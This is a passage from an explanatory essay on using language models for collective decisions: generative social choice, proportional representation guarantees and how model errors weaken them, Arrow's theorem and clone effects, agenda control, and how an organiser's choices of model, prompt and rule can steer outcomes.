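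4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the slate has three statements.

With the ratings above, and only the three original norms to choose from, it would run like this:

| Round | First choices of the people in the pool | Statement added | People assigned to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 full answers, 4 cautions, 5 refusals | Answer fully | 5 who want full answers |
| 2 | 1 full answers, 4 cautions, 5 refusals | Refuse | 5 who want refusals |
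| 3 | 1 full answers, 4 cautions | Answer with cautions | The remaining 5 |

Full answers and refusals tie in the first round, but breaking the tie either way gives the same slate. In the third round, the remaining supporter of full answers rates cautions at only 3. A model might do better by writing a new option, such as "Give the usual dose first, then the main cautions", if all five people would rate it at 4 or more.

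To see why the guarantee holds, imagine a group of at least five people who would all rate some statement *a* at *θ* or higher. Everybody leaves the pool eventually, so consider the first round in which a member of this group leaves. The whole group was still in the pool when that round began, so the fifth-highest rating of *a* was at least *θ*. The model was asked for the statement with the best fifth-highest rating, so the fifth-highest rating of the one it wrote must be at least as high as that of *a*. The five people who rate the new statement highest are assigned to it, so each of them rates it at *θ* or more. One of them belongs to the group, so the group has no complaint.

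The argument works whatever people want, but only if the model can consider the whole pool at once. Suppose 900 people need three statements, so that every group of 300 deserves one, and the model can read only 200 submissions at a time. Suppose also that everybody likes one popular statement, and that for every possible set of 200 people there is a narrow statement that only they like. Each time the model reads 200 submissions, it could correctly return the narrow statement, because those 200 people like it as much as the popular one. Three narrow statements satisfy at most 600 people, which leaves at least 300 with nothing, although they would all have liked the popular statement. Fish and colleagues prove that no procedure can rule this out with queries that small. Even with somewhat larger queries, ruling it out could take an exponential number of them.

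That example is contrived, as they acknowledge. Real opinions have some structure. It would be hard, for instance, to write a statement that people at both extremes love and people in the middle reject. If there are limits on which sets of people a statement can single out, a random sample of submissions is enough to meet the condition with high probability. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of participants, but the bound on it grows with the fourth power of the number of statements, so doubling the length of the slate multiplies the bound by at least sixteen.

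### What people thought of the slates

Fish and colleagues first tried the procedure in November 2023, on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to their users. They surveyed 100 US residents and used GPT-4 to produce five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the best ratings. Of the 100 raters, 75 said their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

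This was an easy test of whether minorities are fairly represented. Four of the five statements were about privacy and users' control over their data, and the fifth was about avoiding false information. None opposed personalisation altogether. When most people broadly agree, even a poor procedure can produce statements they like.

A later study used GPT-4o and a more divisive topic, abortion. Of 100 people, 84 said the slate represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two points on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rating was 5.31, but a baseline slate scored 5.15, so most of that satisfaction didn't depend on the procedure. Any slate with five different positions on abortion may offer most people something close to their own. The researchers also looked for groups with a justified complaint. Such a group would have needed 20 people, and the largest they found had five. A check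 like this can cover only statements that people have rated, whereas the theorem covers every statement anybody could write.

In the chatbot study, GPT-4 also performed the generative task imperfectly. Its statements changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the participants, and they became bland when it had to write for many people at once. It was better at writing for people who already agreed than at identifying them. The researchers therefore used other software to find groups of people with similar views, had the model write a statement for each group, and picked the draft with the best predicted ratings. Because the procedure then chooses only from these drafts, a group is no longer guaranteed fair representation if its best statement is not among them.

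### What happens to the guarantee when the model makes mistakes

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, worked out how much of the guarantee still holds despite such errors. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If fifteen people share 150 words, each controls ten, so the five who want refusals can claim a statement of up to 50 words. If nine out of ten people share an opinion, statements expressing it must take up 90% of the slate, so the condition includes the proportional standard for summaries.

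Their theorem covers four kinds of error:

| Symbol | The model's error | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| *β* | Its predicted ratings are wrong by up to *β* points | A group may end up 2*β* points less satisfied |
| *δ* | Its statement suits supporters up to *δ* points less well than it should | A group may end up *δ* points less satisfied |
| *γ* | Its statement attracts only a share *γ* of the supporters it could have had | A group must be 1/*γ* times as large |
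| *μ* | It considers only statements up to a share *μ* of the permitted length | A group must be 1/*μ* times as large |

Together, these errors mean that a group must be *1/(γμ)* times as large as before to have a claim, and that the claim falls short by up to *2β + δ* rating points. The prediction error counts twice because the model may underrate how much a group would like a good statement and then overrate how much the same people like the one they get.

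Suppose the model finds 80% of the possible supporters (*γ* = 0.8) and uses 90% of the permitted length (*μ* = 0.9). A group that wants a 50-word statement now needs 5 / 0.72, or about 6.9 people, so the five who want refusals no longer have a guarantee. A group of seven would still have one, but if predictions can be wrong by one point, it would ensure only that one of the seven gets a statement they rate at 4 instead of 6. Because *β* is the largest error, not the average one, the guarantee has no force if the model is ever wrong by three points on a scale from 0 to 6, since the allowed shortfall is then six points, the full range of the scale.

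A more sophisticated procedure would not help much. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can improve on *2β + δ*, and that the loss from *γ* and *μ* is close to the smallest possible for long slates.

Those are worst cases, and in simulations with random errors the procedure did much better than the theorem requires. But errors could still make it fail the full condition. With 60 simulated people and perfect answers, the most thorough version of the procedure met the condition in all 100 trials. It failed in 45 trials when ratings could be off by one point (the highest possible rating was 12.5), statements could suit people one point less well, and *γ* and *μ* were both 0.85. With errors twice as large, it failed in every trial.

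The researchers also built a working system, PROSE, and tested it on reviews of a birth control pill and a weight-loss drug, and on residents' suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared its slates with several alternatives, including giving GPT-4o all the opinions and asking for a proportional list. They then sampled 100 statements for each dataset and checked how many would give some group a justified complaint. Between 5% and 19% did so against PROSE's slates, compared with 13% to 65% against the lists GPT-4o wrote directly. An organiser who only asks a model for proportionality is therefore likely to get a less proportional list than PROSE would produce. However, GPT-4o itself estimated the ratings behind these figures, using a different prompt from the one in PROSE, and the reviewers and residents never saw the slates.

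A proportional slate can also be unpleasant to read. One of PROSE's slates contains both "This pill works well after initial side effects settle down" and "This pill works well after initial side effects subside", and ends with "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues explain that a short statement can win a few enthusiastic supporters early on, which leaves too few people to support a longer statement that would have covered everyone with that view.

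### When the group needs one statement

A slate can include separate statements that an assistant should answer fully, refuse, or answer with cautions. Such a slate accurately represents a divided group, but the assistant can't follow all three statements. If the group needs a single norm, a minority can't have its own statement, so any guarantee of fair representation has to take another form.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proposes giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group with 30% of the participants can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. The larger the group, the smaller the share of statements its members must prefer. Statements that no group can block form the "proportional veto core", a concept Moulin introduced in the early 1980s.

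There are infinitely many possible statements, so the paper defines "70% of the statements" as any set of statements that accounts for 70% of what the model writes. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, would pick the insult. Under the veto rule, the insulted minority could block it if they make up more than 1% of the group, because they prefer the other 99% of the statements.

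But this makes a minority's power depend on which statements the model tends to write. The five people who want refusals are a third of the group, so they can block full answers if they all prefer more than two thirds of the model's statements. If 10% of those statements recommend full answers and the five prefer all the others, they can block full answers. If 40% do, the five need other people to join them, even though nobody's views have changed. The paper accepts that the organiser must choose a distribution that participants find broadly acceptable, and suggests, for example, having the model write from the perspective of randomly chosen participants.

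A practical way to find such a statement is to sample statements from the model and ask people which they like least. With high probability, this can find one that meets the condition to within a tolerance *ε*. The number of samples needed doesn't grow with the population, but it grows roughly with 1/*ε*<sup>2</sup>, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many. In experiments with simulated voters, statements that a language model wrote as common ground usually came close to meeting the condition too. The statements did significantly worse when the model wasn't adapted to the population.

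### Choosing each word fairly

All these methods apply their fairness rule to finished statements. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) object that this leaves the model in control of the agenda, because nobody can see which compromises it made while writing. They instead apply the rule during writing, at each token (a word or part of a word).

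Each participant has a stand-in, which can be a language model prompted with that person's opinion. The stand-in gives a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a statement gives the chance that the stand-in would write exactly that text, and Blair and Larson treat this number as the participant's utility. The measure is convenient but rough, because people can agree with a sentence they would never have written, and each extra token can only lower the score, which favours short statements.

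Their first method produces a lottery over complete statements. It chooses the probabilities that maximise the product of everyone's expected utilities, which is the Nash product applied to a lottery. Any such lottery is in the "ex-ante core". This means that there is no group *S* and alternative lottery *p′* for which

*(|S| / n) × u<sub>i</sub>(p′) ≥ u<sub>i</sub>(p)*

holds for every member *i* of *S*, and strictly for at least one. Here *p* is the chosen lottery, and *u<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s expected utility. A third of the participants, for example, control a third of the probability, and they can't all do at least as well by spending it themselves, with someone doing better.

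In the medicine example, if people value only their first choice, the lottery gives each norm the same chance as drawing one ballot at random would. If everyone instead values their second choice 60% as much as their first, the best lottery puts all the probability on cautions. The five who want refusals could use their third of the probability to get a one-in-three chance of a refusal, worth 0.33 to each, but a guaranteed caution is worth 0.6. The method can therefore find a good compromise if one exists. Otherwise, it is fair only before the draw, and the norm drawn may be the last choice of most of the group.

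The lottery is also hard to compute. A statement of 50 tokens with three options for each has about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> versions, too many to list. Blair and Larson tested the lottery on artificial texts of four tokens with three options for each, or 81 possible texts. In these tests, no group could do better by leaving the lottery, but groups could do better by leaving a uniform lottery or the single text with the highest total utility.

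For real statements, a second method searches for the single text that is best for the worst-off participant, in the spirit of the least-misery rule. It either looks a few tokens ahead or keeps several promising drafts going at once. Its statements fitted the least satisfied participant better than those of the baselines, including the Habermas Machine. However, the participants in this framework are stand-ins, whereas real people ranked the Habermas Machine's statements to choose a winner. The result therefore doesn't show that the least satisfied person in a real group would notice the improvement.

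The method also leaves the model some control over the agenda. At each step, a base model can propose a short list of likely next tokens, and the stand-ins' preferences only affect the choice among them. If the text so far is "The assistant should" and the base model proposes "provide", "offer" and "always", the five people who want refusals can't make the next word "refuse". The guarantee covers only texts that the base model's proposals can produce, just as the veto rule depends on what the model tends to write.

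### Representing people who never took part

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) extends these ideas to a chatbot's everyday answers. If a user asked whether military service should be compulsory, the chatbot would consult simulations of individual people, such as residents of the user's country, and base its answer on their responses. Consulting thousands of simulations for each question would be slow, so the system has to pick perhaps ten out of a thousand.

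Their condition gives larger groups more than one place. With ten places, a group that makes up 20% of the people is entitled to two. If all its members would rate some unselected response at a certain level or higher, at least two selected responses must each get that rating or higher from someone in the group. The selection works like a market. Each person starts with the same budget, and each response costs a tenth of everyone's combined budget. The software starts by requiring the highest possible rating, then gradually lowers the required rating. As soon as the people who rate a response high enough can afford it together, they buy it.

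Kraiczy and colleagues prove that the simulated sample can be much smaller than the population, because the required size grows only with the logarithm of the population. The proof assumes that everyone's ratings follow from their position in a shared space of opinions, and the guarantee weakens as the simulations become less accurate. In tests on political questions and personal advice, the method met the condition more often than random selection or ordinary clustering. But the researchers had no ratings from the people being simulated, so they could only measure how well ten simulations represented the other simulations.

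The guarantee also covers only the choice of the ten responses, not how a model combines them into one text. Summaries have been found to lose minority views at this step, which the researchers leave to future work.

### Can models predict what people would think?

Any procedure in which a model stands in for participants depends on how accurately the model predicts their preferences. A single mistake can leave a group without a statement. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that one of the five people who want refusals prefers cautions. By its predictions, five people now prefer cautions and four prefer refusals. The first two rounds produce statements for full answers and cautions. The pool then contains four people who want refusals and one who wants full answers. Cautions is the only norm acceptable to everyone in the pool, so it goes on the slate a second time. The five people who want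 refusals would have rated "refuse" at 6, but they all end up with a statement they rate at 3.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) argues that models are weak at predicting preferences, especially on contested topics, and that generative social choice is among the approaches that rely on such predictions. Its main evidence comes from 1,320 discussions in which five models debated subjects that real citizens' assemblies had considered. Before each discussion, the models answered a survey that the citizens had also taken, and their answers varied only about a third as much as the citizens' did. Discussion made the citizens' reasons and policy choices more consistent with each other, but it had only about 30% as much effect on the models, and the effect reversed on some ethical questions. The paper also cites a comparison of 54 models with 526 people, in which the models' answers were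 less consistent in this way than people's in 19 of 24 cases.

This is good evidence against replacing a citizens' assembly with five chatbots. It is less direct evidence about whether models can predict people's views, because the models gave their own answers. A model with bland opinions might still correctly predict that someone who has written three angry paragraphs about overdoses will dislike full answers. The most relevant part of the study is a small pilot in which Flechtner gave the models profiles based on real groups of citizens. The models' answers then differed more than the citizens' did, with an average distance of 27.7 compared with 18.8. If models also exaggerate differences when they predict individuals' ratings, they could miss statements that opposing groups would both accept. This still needs testing, because the pilot used only three topics and two models, and its profiles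 described groups rather than individuals.

Supporters have direct evidence on how well a model can predict people's ratings. In the abortion study, each of the 100 participants answered several questions at length and rated five example statements. Fish and colleagues hid one rating at a time and had GPT-4o predict it from the participant's other answers and ratings. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It did almost as well when comparing two participants' ratings of the same statement (83.3%), so its accuracy didn't come only from identifying popular statements.

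Boehmer and colleagues had much less information about each person. They used the Bowling Green consultation, where residents had written comments and voted on other people's. For each of 51 residents, GPT-4o scored five comments that the person had voted for and five that they had voted against. For 84% of the residents, the comments they had voted for got the higher average score. Averaging over ten comments hides many individual errors, so this result is weaker than the similar figure from the abortion study. A rough calculation, assuming random errors of the same size for everyone, suggests that a model could reach 84% while scoring a liked comment above a disliked one only about two thirds of the time.

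Boehmer and colleagues also tested a second prompt, the one they used to evaluate PROSE, and it also got 84% right. But the gaps the two prompts produced for individual residents were barely correlated (0.13). They take this as a sign that the second prompt is an independent check on the first. The low correlation also suggests that a resident's preferences can look clear with one prompt and faint with the other, so the choice of prompt could affect whose views end up on the slate.

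On this evidence, GPT-4o predicted people's preferences much better than chance but not well enough for the formal guarantee. Current models may well do better. Asking participants for a few sample ratings as well as an opinion, as the abortion study did, probably helps. How evenly the errors are spread across people matters most, because a model with a small average error could still be badly wrong about people with unusual views, whom the guarantee exists to protect. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) adds that such methods rest on unexplored assumptions about opinions, including how people handle their own conflicting preferences. For example, someone who hasn't decided between cautions and refusals has no fixed rating for a model to predict.

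Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that doesn't rely on prediction. Before adopting a slate, the organiser asks participants to rate it alongside statements that participants wrote themselves. If a large enough group has a justified complaint based on one of those statements, the organiser rejects the slate and either reruns the process or picks a slate using the real ratings. In the example with the misread submission, the slate would fail if one of the five people who want refusals had written "The assistant should refuse", because all five would rate that statement at 6.

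## Does writing new compromise options escape Arrow's impossibility theorem?

When a group needs a single norm, a model could try to write a new one that everybody accepts instead of choosing from the existing options. Whether this avoids the problem that Kenneth Arrow found with ranking three or more options depends on exactly what he proved.

### What the theorem forbids

Arrow considered procedures that turn a group's rankings into one collective ranking. The organiser first fixes the people and the options, then chooses a procedure without knowing how anyone will rank the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions on the procedure:

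| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure accepts every possible combination of individual rankings. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking agrees. |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's. |
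| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. |

The theorem states that if there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

Head-to-head majority voting fails the social ordering condition because it can produce Condorcet's cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Arrow later defended this condition by arguing that a result shouldn't depend on the path a group takes to it. In the cycle, C wins if the group votes on A and B first and then puts the winner against C, but A wins if the group starts with B and C.

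The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it fails independence. In the original group of fifteen, C (refuse) has 14 points and A (answer fully) has 12. Suppose the five people who rank the norms C, B, A change their ballots to B, C, A. C drops to 9 points and falls behind A, although nobody has changed how they rank A against C.

The theorem means that any procedure will break at least one condition for some set of rankings, not that every group faces a paradox. The original fifteen, for example, have a clear head-to-head winner in B (answer with cautions). The theorem also doesn't apply to a choice between two options, or to procedures that use more information than rankings. These limits leave several ways a newly written option might help.

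### When a new option settles the matter

Suppose a model writes norm D, which sets different rules for common medicines, prescription drugs and users who have mentioned self-harm. If all fifteen people rank D first, the weak Pareto condition alone puts it at the top. Plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count and head-to-head voting all pick it, and so do the additive and least-misery rules if people's ratings match their rankings. The theorem still applies to the order of the other norms, but the group no longer needs that order.

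A new option can help even if it is nobody's favourite. In the group of fifteen, five people rank the norms A, B, C, five rank them B, C, A and five rank them C, A, B. If everyone puts a new norm, D, second, D beats each of the others by ten votes to five, which ends the deadlock. D also wins the Borda count, with 30 points to 20 for each of the others. But because D has no first-choice votes, it gets no votes under plurality and is eliminated first under instant runoff. An organiser who asks a model for compromises and then counts only first choices may therefore discard the best one.

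A text can also win wide support by leaving out whatever people disagree about. All fifteen might accept "The assistant should be sensible about doses", but they would disagree again as soon as somebody asked about a dose.

### Options along a single line

Another way around the theorem is to drop the unrestricted domain condition. If people's preferences follow a pattern, a procedure only has to work for rankings that fit the pattern.

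The best-known pattern is single-peakedness. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be ordered, such as from permissive to strict, so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always produces a consistent ranking when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, the person in the middle when everyone lines up by their favourite.

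The original fifteen fit this pattern. Six favour A, four favour B and five favour C, so the eighth person in line favours B. The group with the cycle doesn't fit, because five of its members rank the norms C, A, B. They most want a refusal but prefer a full answer to cautions, perhaps because they think cautions give false reassurance.

A model could encourage single-peaked preferences by writing options that differ in only one respect, such as the number of warnings. But this won't change the minds of people who think half-measures are worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to a shared structure, though discussing a question together may affect people differently from reading a model's list.

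Somebody also has to choose the line along which the options vary. If they differ only in strictness, a participant who mainly cares whether the user is an adult has no option that addresses this concern. Adding age limits would represent that person better, but the options would then vary in two ways, and Black's result would no longer guarantee a consistent majority.

### Comparing strength of feeling

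People can show in prose how much they care, which rankings leave out. Arrow excluded this information because he rejected comparing the strength of different people's preferences, so a procedure that uses it is outside the theorem's original setting.

The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include numerical ratings and found that they don't solve the problem on their own. Unless the ratings are comparable between people, a similar impossibility returns. An example with two people and two norms shows why:

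| | Answer fully | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ratings | 8 | 4 |
| Ben's ratings | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 9 | 7 |
| Ben's ratings on a scale three times as large | 3 | 9 |
| New sum | 11 | 13 |

Ben's preferences are the same in both cases, but the additive rule switches from full answers to refusals. If nothing shows which of Ben's scales matches Ana's, the sum has no clear meaning. The Nash product, which multiplies the ratings, avoids this problem. It favours refusals with either of Ben's scales (12 to 8, or 36 to 24). But if Ben added ten points to both of his original ratings, the product would favour full answers by 88 to 52, so its result depends on where each person's zero lies.

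A model that combines paragraphs faces the same problem, though there are no ratings. Suppose Ana writes that a refusal would be infuriating, and Ben writes that a relative once took too many pills and that the assistant should probably refuse. If the collective statement leans towards Ana, the model has in effect given Ana's anger more weight than Ben's worry. Neither of them can see that comparison or correct it. Ben's "probably" may also have reduced his influence, since models that reviewed research papers gave lower scores to hesitant wording.

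Ratings still require comparing preferences between people, though they make that comparison easier to see. In generative social choice, Fish and colleagues compare everyone's ratings with the same level *θ*, which assumes that a 6 means the same thing to each person. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, so Arrow's theorem applies to the step that combines them.

Verbal grades need a weaker assumption. If participants grade each norm as good, acceptable or bad, the organiser can rank the norms by their median grades. For an odd number of people, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Suppose the original fifteen grade their first choice good, their second acceptable and their last bad. A's median grade is then bad, while B and C tie at acceptable. Majority judgment, a more detailed version of this method, uses the remaining grades to break the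 tie and would choose B.

But people must mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable". If they might use very different standards, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies. An organiser can at least define the grades in advance and let participants grade the options themselves, instead of having a model infer their grades.

### When a new option is a near-copy

Arrow's theorem still applies when a model adds new options. If the model writes seven norms to go with A, B and C, the theorem applies to all ten. New options can also change the outcome without giving anyone a better choice.

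Suppose a model adds A′, a slight rewording of "answer fully". Of the six people who favour full answers, three now put A first and three put A′ first. Under plurality voting, C gets five votes, B four, and A and A′ three each. C wins, so the assistant refuses, although nobody's opinion about doses has changed.

Such a split can even defeat a majority. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), 62 voters prefer one option and 38 prefer another. Adding a copy of the majority's option splits the 62 voters 28 to 34, and the option with 38 votes wins.

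The Borda count has the opposite weakness, because copies can help the option they resemble. Suppose a model adds two slightly worse versions of "refuse", and everyone ranks them just below C. The five people who rank C above B now place both new options between C and B, which widens C's lead by two points on each of those ballots. C ends up with 44 points and B with 39.

| Options | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Schulze |
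|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | C | B | B |
| With one near-copy of A | C | C | B | B |
| With two slightly worse copies of C | A | C | C | B |

Instant runoff resists the near-copy of A because it eliminates one of the two versions and transfers its votes to the other. The Schulze method resists it for a different reason. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines the method using the margin in each head-to-head contest. A chain of victories, such as B beating C and C beating A, is as strong as its smallest margin. An option wins if its strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

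A copy takes no votes from the original in these contests. Anyone who prefers B to A also prefers B to A′, so B beats each by nine votes to six. The copy doesn't create stronger chains either. If everyone ranks A and A′ next to each other, both have the same margins against every other norm, so any chain that passes through A′ could pass through A instead without getting weaker.

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists this property, "independence of clones", among those the method satisfies. But the property covers only perfect clones, which every voter ranks next to each other. In a large group, a few people will usually rank something between two similar statements. Delemazure proves that with four or more options, the Schulze method and instant runoff can both fail even when almost everyone treats two options as copies.

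In one of the paper's examples, all but 13 of 1,300 voters rank options *a* and *b* next to each other. With both on the ballot, *a* wins under the Schulze method. Without *b*, *c* wins, and without *a*, *d* wins. So adding a near-copy can make a position win when it would lose with only one version on the ballot. However, the example relies on near ties, since no margin exceeds 12 votes apart from *a*'s large win over *b*.

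Such failures may be uncommon in practice. Delemazure analysed rankings from Scottish elections, figure-skating judges and the Habermas Machine research. The Habermas Machine data comprised 2,581 sets of rankings, in each of which five people ranked four AI-written statements. The closer two options were to being perfect clones, the less likely removing them was to change the result, especially under rules such as Schulze. The Schulze method therefore protects well against repetitive drafts, but not against missing ones.

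### When every compromise loses to another

Some conflicts have no stable compromise, however many options a model writes. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo decide by majority vote how to divide 100 units of computing time, and each wants as much as possible.

| Current division (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | New proposal | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) | (60, 0, 40) | Ana and Cleo |
| (60, 0, 40) | (0, 45, 55) | Ben and Cleo |
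| (0, 45, 55) | (50, 50, 0) | Ana and Ben |

Each proposal wins two to one, and after three votes the group is back where it started. A model might suggest an equal split, which many people would consider fair, but that would also lose to (50, 50, 0). Whatever the current division, a proposer can take one person's share and divide it between the other two. No division is a Condorcet winner, so the result depends on who makes proposals and when they stop.

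The proposer can even use majority votes to leave everyone worse off. Suppose the group starts at (33, 33, 33) and can leave units unused. Ana and Ben vote for (50, 49, 0), then Ana and Cleo vote for (51, 0, 1). Finally, Ben and Cleo vote for (0, 1, 2), which leaves all three people with far less than they had at the start.

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) shows a similar problem when options vary in two or more ways. The medicine norms, for example, could vary in how many cautions the assistant gives and how old a user must be. Each possible norm is then a point on a map, and people prefer norms closer to their own ideal point. Unless one point beats or ties with every other, which is rare, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal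 Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to much more general preferences and shows that votes can lead even to options that everybody likes less than some alternative.

Generative social choice, which treats every possible statement as a candidate, creates the kind of large, varied set of options that McKelvey studied.

Still, the theorem shows that such a series of votes exists, not that groups usually end up in strange places. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, describe several limits on a proposer's power:

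- The proposer must know everyone's preferences.
- People must vote sincerely, and must support a new option even if they find it only slightly better than the current one.
- The proposer needs a favourable procedure. If the final vote is always against the existing norm, the proposer can only get something that a majority prefers to it.
- Moving away from the centre of opinion can take an impractical number of votes, with proposals that jump back and forth across the map.

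Feld and colleagues measure the last effect with the "yolk". A median line crosses the map with no more than half of the people's ideal points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If the circle shrinks to a single point, that point is unbeaten. The smaller the yolk, the more votes it takes to move the group outwards, while moving it towards the centre stays easy.

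A language model weakens the first limit. It can read everyone's submissions and predict how each person would rate a new draft, which is close to the information McKelvey's proposer needs. It can also write the next proposal with little effort after each vote. The pull towards the centre remains, and Delemazure notes that most real profiles with many voters do have a Condorcet winner. Group decisions about medicine doses may therefore be much more stable than decisions about dividing computing time, where one person's gain is another's loss.

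### Compromises written for coalitions

Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, tested whether a language model could write texts that bring a majority together. They simulated groups of 10 to 1,000 participants, each with an ideal sentence about how to deal with global warming. Everyone started in a coalition of one.

A program called the mediator then picked two coalitions, and GPT-3.5, an old model, wrote ten short sentences that combined their positions. Software converted the sentences to lists of numbers and proposed the sentence closest to the average of the two positions, weighted toward the larger coalition. In the simplest version, participants joined the new coalition if its sentence was closer to their ideal than the status quo. The process repeated until one coalition had a majority.

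With the best prompt, this took 4.8 rounds on average, and two other wordings took 5.1 and 5.5. Writing several drafts and choosing between them helped, since the average rose to 7.5 rounds when GPT-3.5 wrote only one sentence for each pair of coalitions. It rose to 41.8 when GPT-3.5 wrote a random sentence. Some combinations of settings sometimes failed to produce a majority even after 10,000 rounds. In those versions, a coalition's members could leave only if enough of them approved, and nobody accepted a text worse than the status quo.

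No real people took part, and the simulation assumed that people prefer whichever text is closer in meaning to their own. That is a poor assumption for norms, because "the assistant should give doses" and "the assistant should not give doses" share most of their content.

The process also ends before a cycle could appear. Participants compare each proposal with the status quo, and the process stops once a majority accepts one. If Ana, Ben and Cleo started with nothing, Ana and Ben would accept (50, 50, 0), and nobody would check whether Ben and Cleo could do better together. Stopping there is reasonable if the group needs a decision, but the result then depends on which coalitions the mediator happened to pair. Briman and colleagues list majority dominance as a problem for future work and suggest proportional methods as a remedy.

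### Measuring how badly a rule fails

Arrow's conditions are all or nothing, so a rule that fails once in a million elections counts the same as one that fails every time. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) instead scores how well a rule does on a particular profile.

To calculate their independence score, they remove each option in turn, recalculate the ranking and compare it with the original order of the remaining options. A score of 1 means the order never changes, and 0 means it reverses completely every time.

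Their unanimity score is based on the pair of options whose collective order has the least support. If the share of voters who agree with that order, *M*, is below one half, the score is *M* / (1 − *M*). Otherwise it is 1. The next table shows both scores for the original fifteen people, with the norms under instant runoff ranked by how late they are eliminated.

| Rule | Collective ranking | Independence score | Unanimity score |
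|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A, C, B | 0 | 0.5 |
| Instant runoff | C, A, B | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Borda | B, C, A | 1 | 1 |

Under plurality, removing any one of the three norms reverses the order of the other two. Plurality and instant runoff both rank C above B, although only five of the fifteen people agree and ten do not, a ratio of 0.5.

Sana and colleagues calculated these scores for 1,070 Scottish local elections. The Borda count had the highest scores most often. In one ward in Renfrewshire in 2022, it scored 0.93 for independence and 1 for unanimity. Plurality scored 0.80 and 0.44. The single transferable vote, a version of instant runoff that fills several seats, scored 0.73 and 0.44.

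The Borda count's good record comes from elections in which no single person or program wrote all the candidates, so it may not carry over to a process in which a model can add any number of options. Sana and colleagues connect their result to work by the economist Eric Maskin, who relaxed Arrow's independence condition so that a rule can use the number of options a voter ranks between two others as a sign of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. The relaxed condition can single out the Borda count. But in the example with two extra versions of "refuse", C's supporters seemed to prefer C to B more strongly only because a model had written more options for them to rank between the two.

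### How much power moves to the writer

Writing new options helps most when people disagree because the original list left out something they could all accept. It can't reconcile people who want incompatible things. Even where a good compromise exists, the writer has a large influence over the result, because the writer can determine which positions are available, which differences people vote on and when the search stops. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a final vote between two drafts, but whoever produced those drafts has already eliminated every other option.

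An organiser can estimate how much the writer mattered by inviting participants, and perhaps a different model, to propose alternatives to the winning statement. The group could then vote on each alternative against that statement. If the statement beats them all, the group probably has a stable compromise, although nobody can test every possible text. If several alternatives beat the statement and also beat each other in a circle, writing more drafts won't settle the matter. The group then needs another way to decide, such as a lottery, taking turns or a rule that it agrees on before seeing the drafts.

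## How far can an organiser steer the result through model, prompt and rule?

An organiser can change the result without altering anyone's submission. Turning the submissions into a published statement involves many decisions, and most have more than one defensible answer.

| Decision | One defensible choice | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Remove unclear submissions | Keep everything readable |
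| Merging | Count identical submissions once | Count each of them |
| Model | The one with the best test scores | One the organiser can run privately |
| Prompt | Ask for the group's view | Ask for common ground |
| Temperature (how much chance affects the wording) | Low, for stable output | Higher, for more varied drafts |
| Number of runs | One | Twenty, followed by a choice |
| Scoring formula | Average rating | Total rating |
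| Draft to publish | The one with the highest score | The clearest of the top few |

In the medicine example, merging identical letters can by itself decide the result. Six people rank the norms A (answer fully), B (answer with cautions), C (refuse), five rank them C, B, A, and four rank them B, C, A. Suppose three of the five who rank refusal first sent the same campaign letter. If the organiser counts all three copies, instant runoff eliminates B, and C beats A by nine votes to six. If the organiser counts the letter once, C has only three first choices, so instant runoff eliminates C, and B beats A by seven to six.

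### Steering without meaning to

The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) describe in *The garden of forking paths* how choices like these can mislead honest researchers. In their example, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a maths test depending on whether the questions are about health care or the military. If the effect appeared only among men, only among women, or only in the health-care questions, the researcher could explain any of these results as support for the theory. Even a researcher who runs only one analysis may have picked it because of how the data looked.

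Gelman and Loken distinguish four situations:

- Only one analysis is possible.
- Several are possible, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
- The researcher runs one analysis but would have run a different one on different data.
- The researcher runs many analyses and reports the best.

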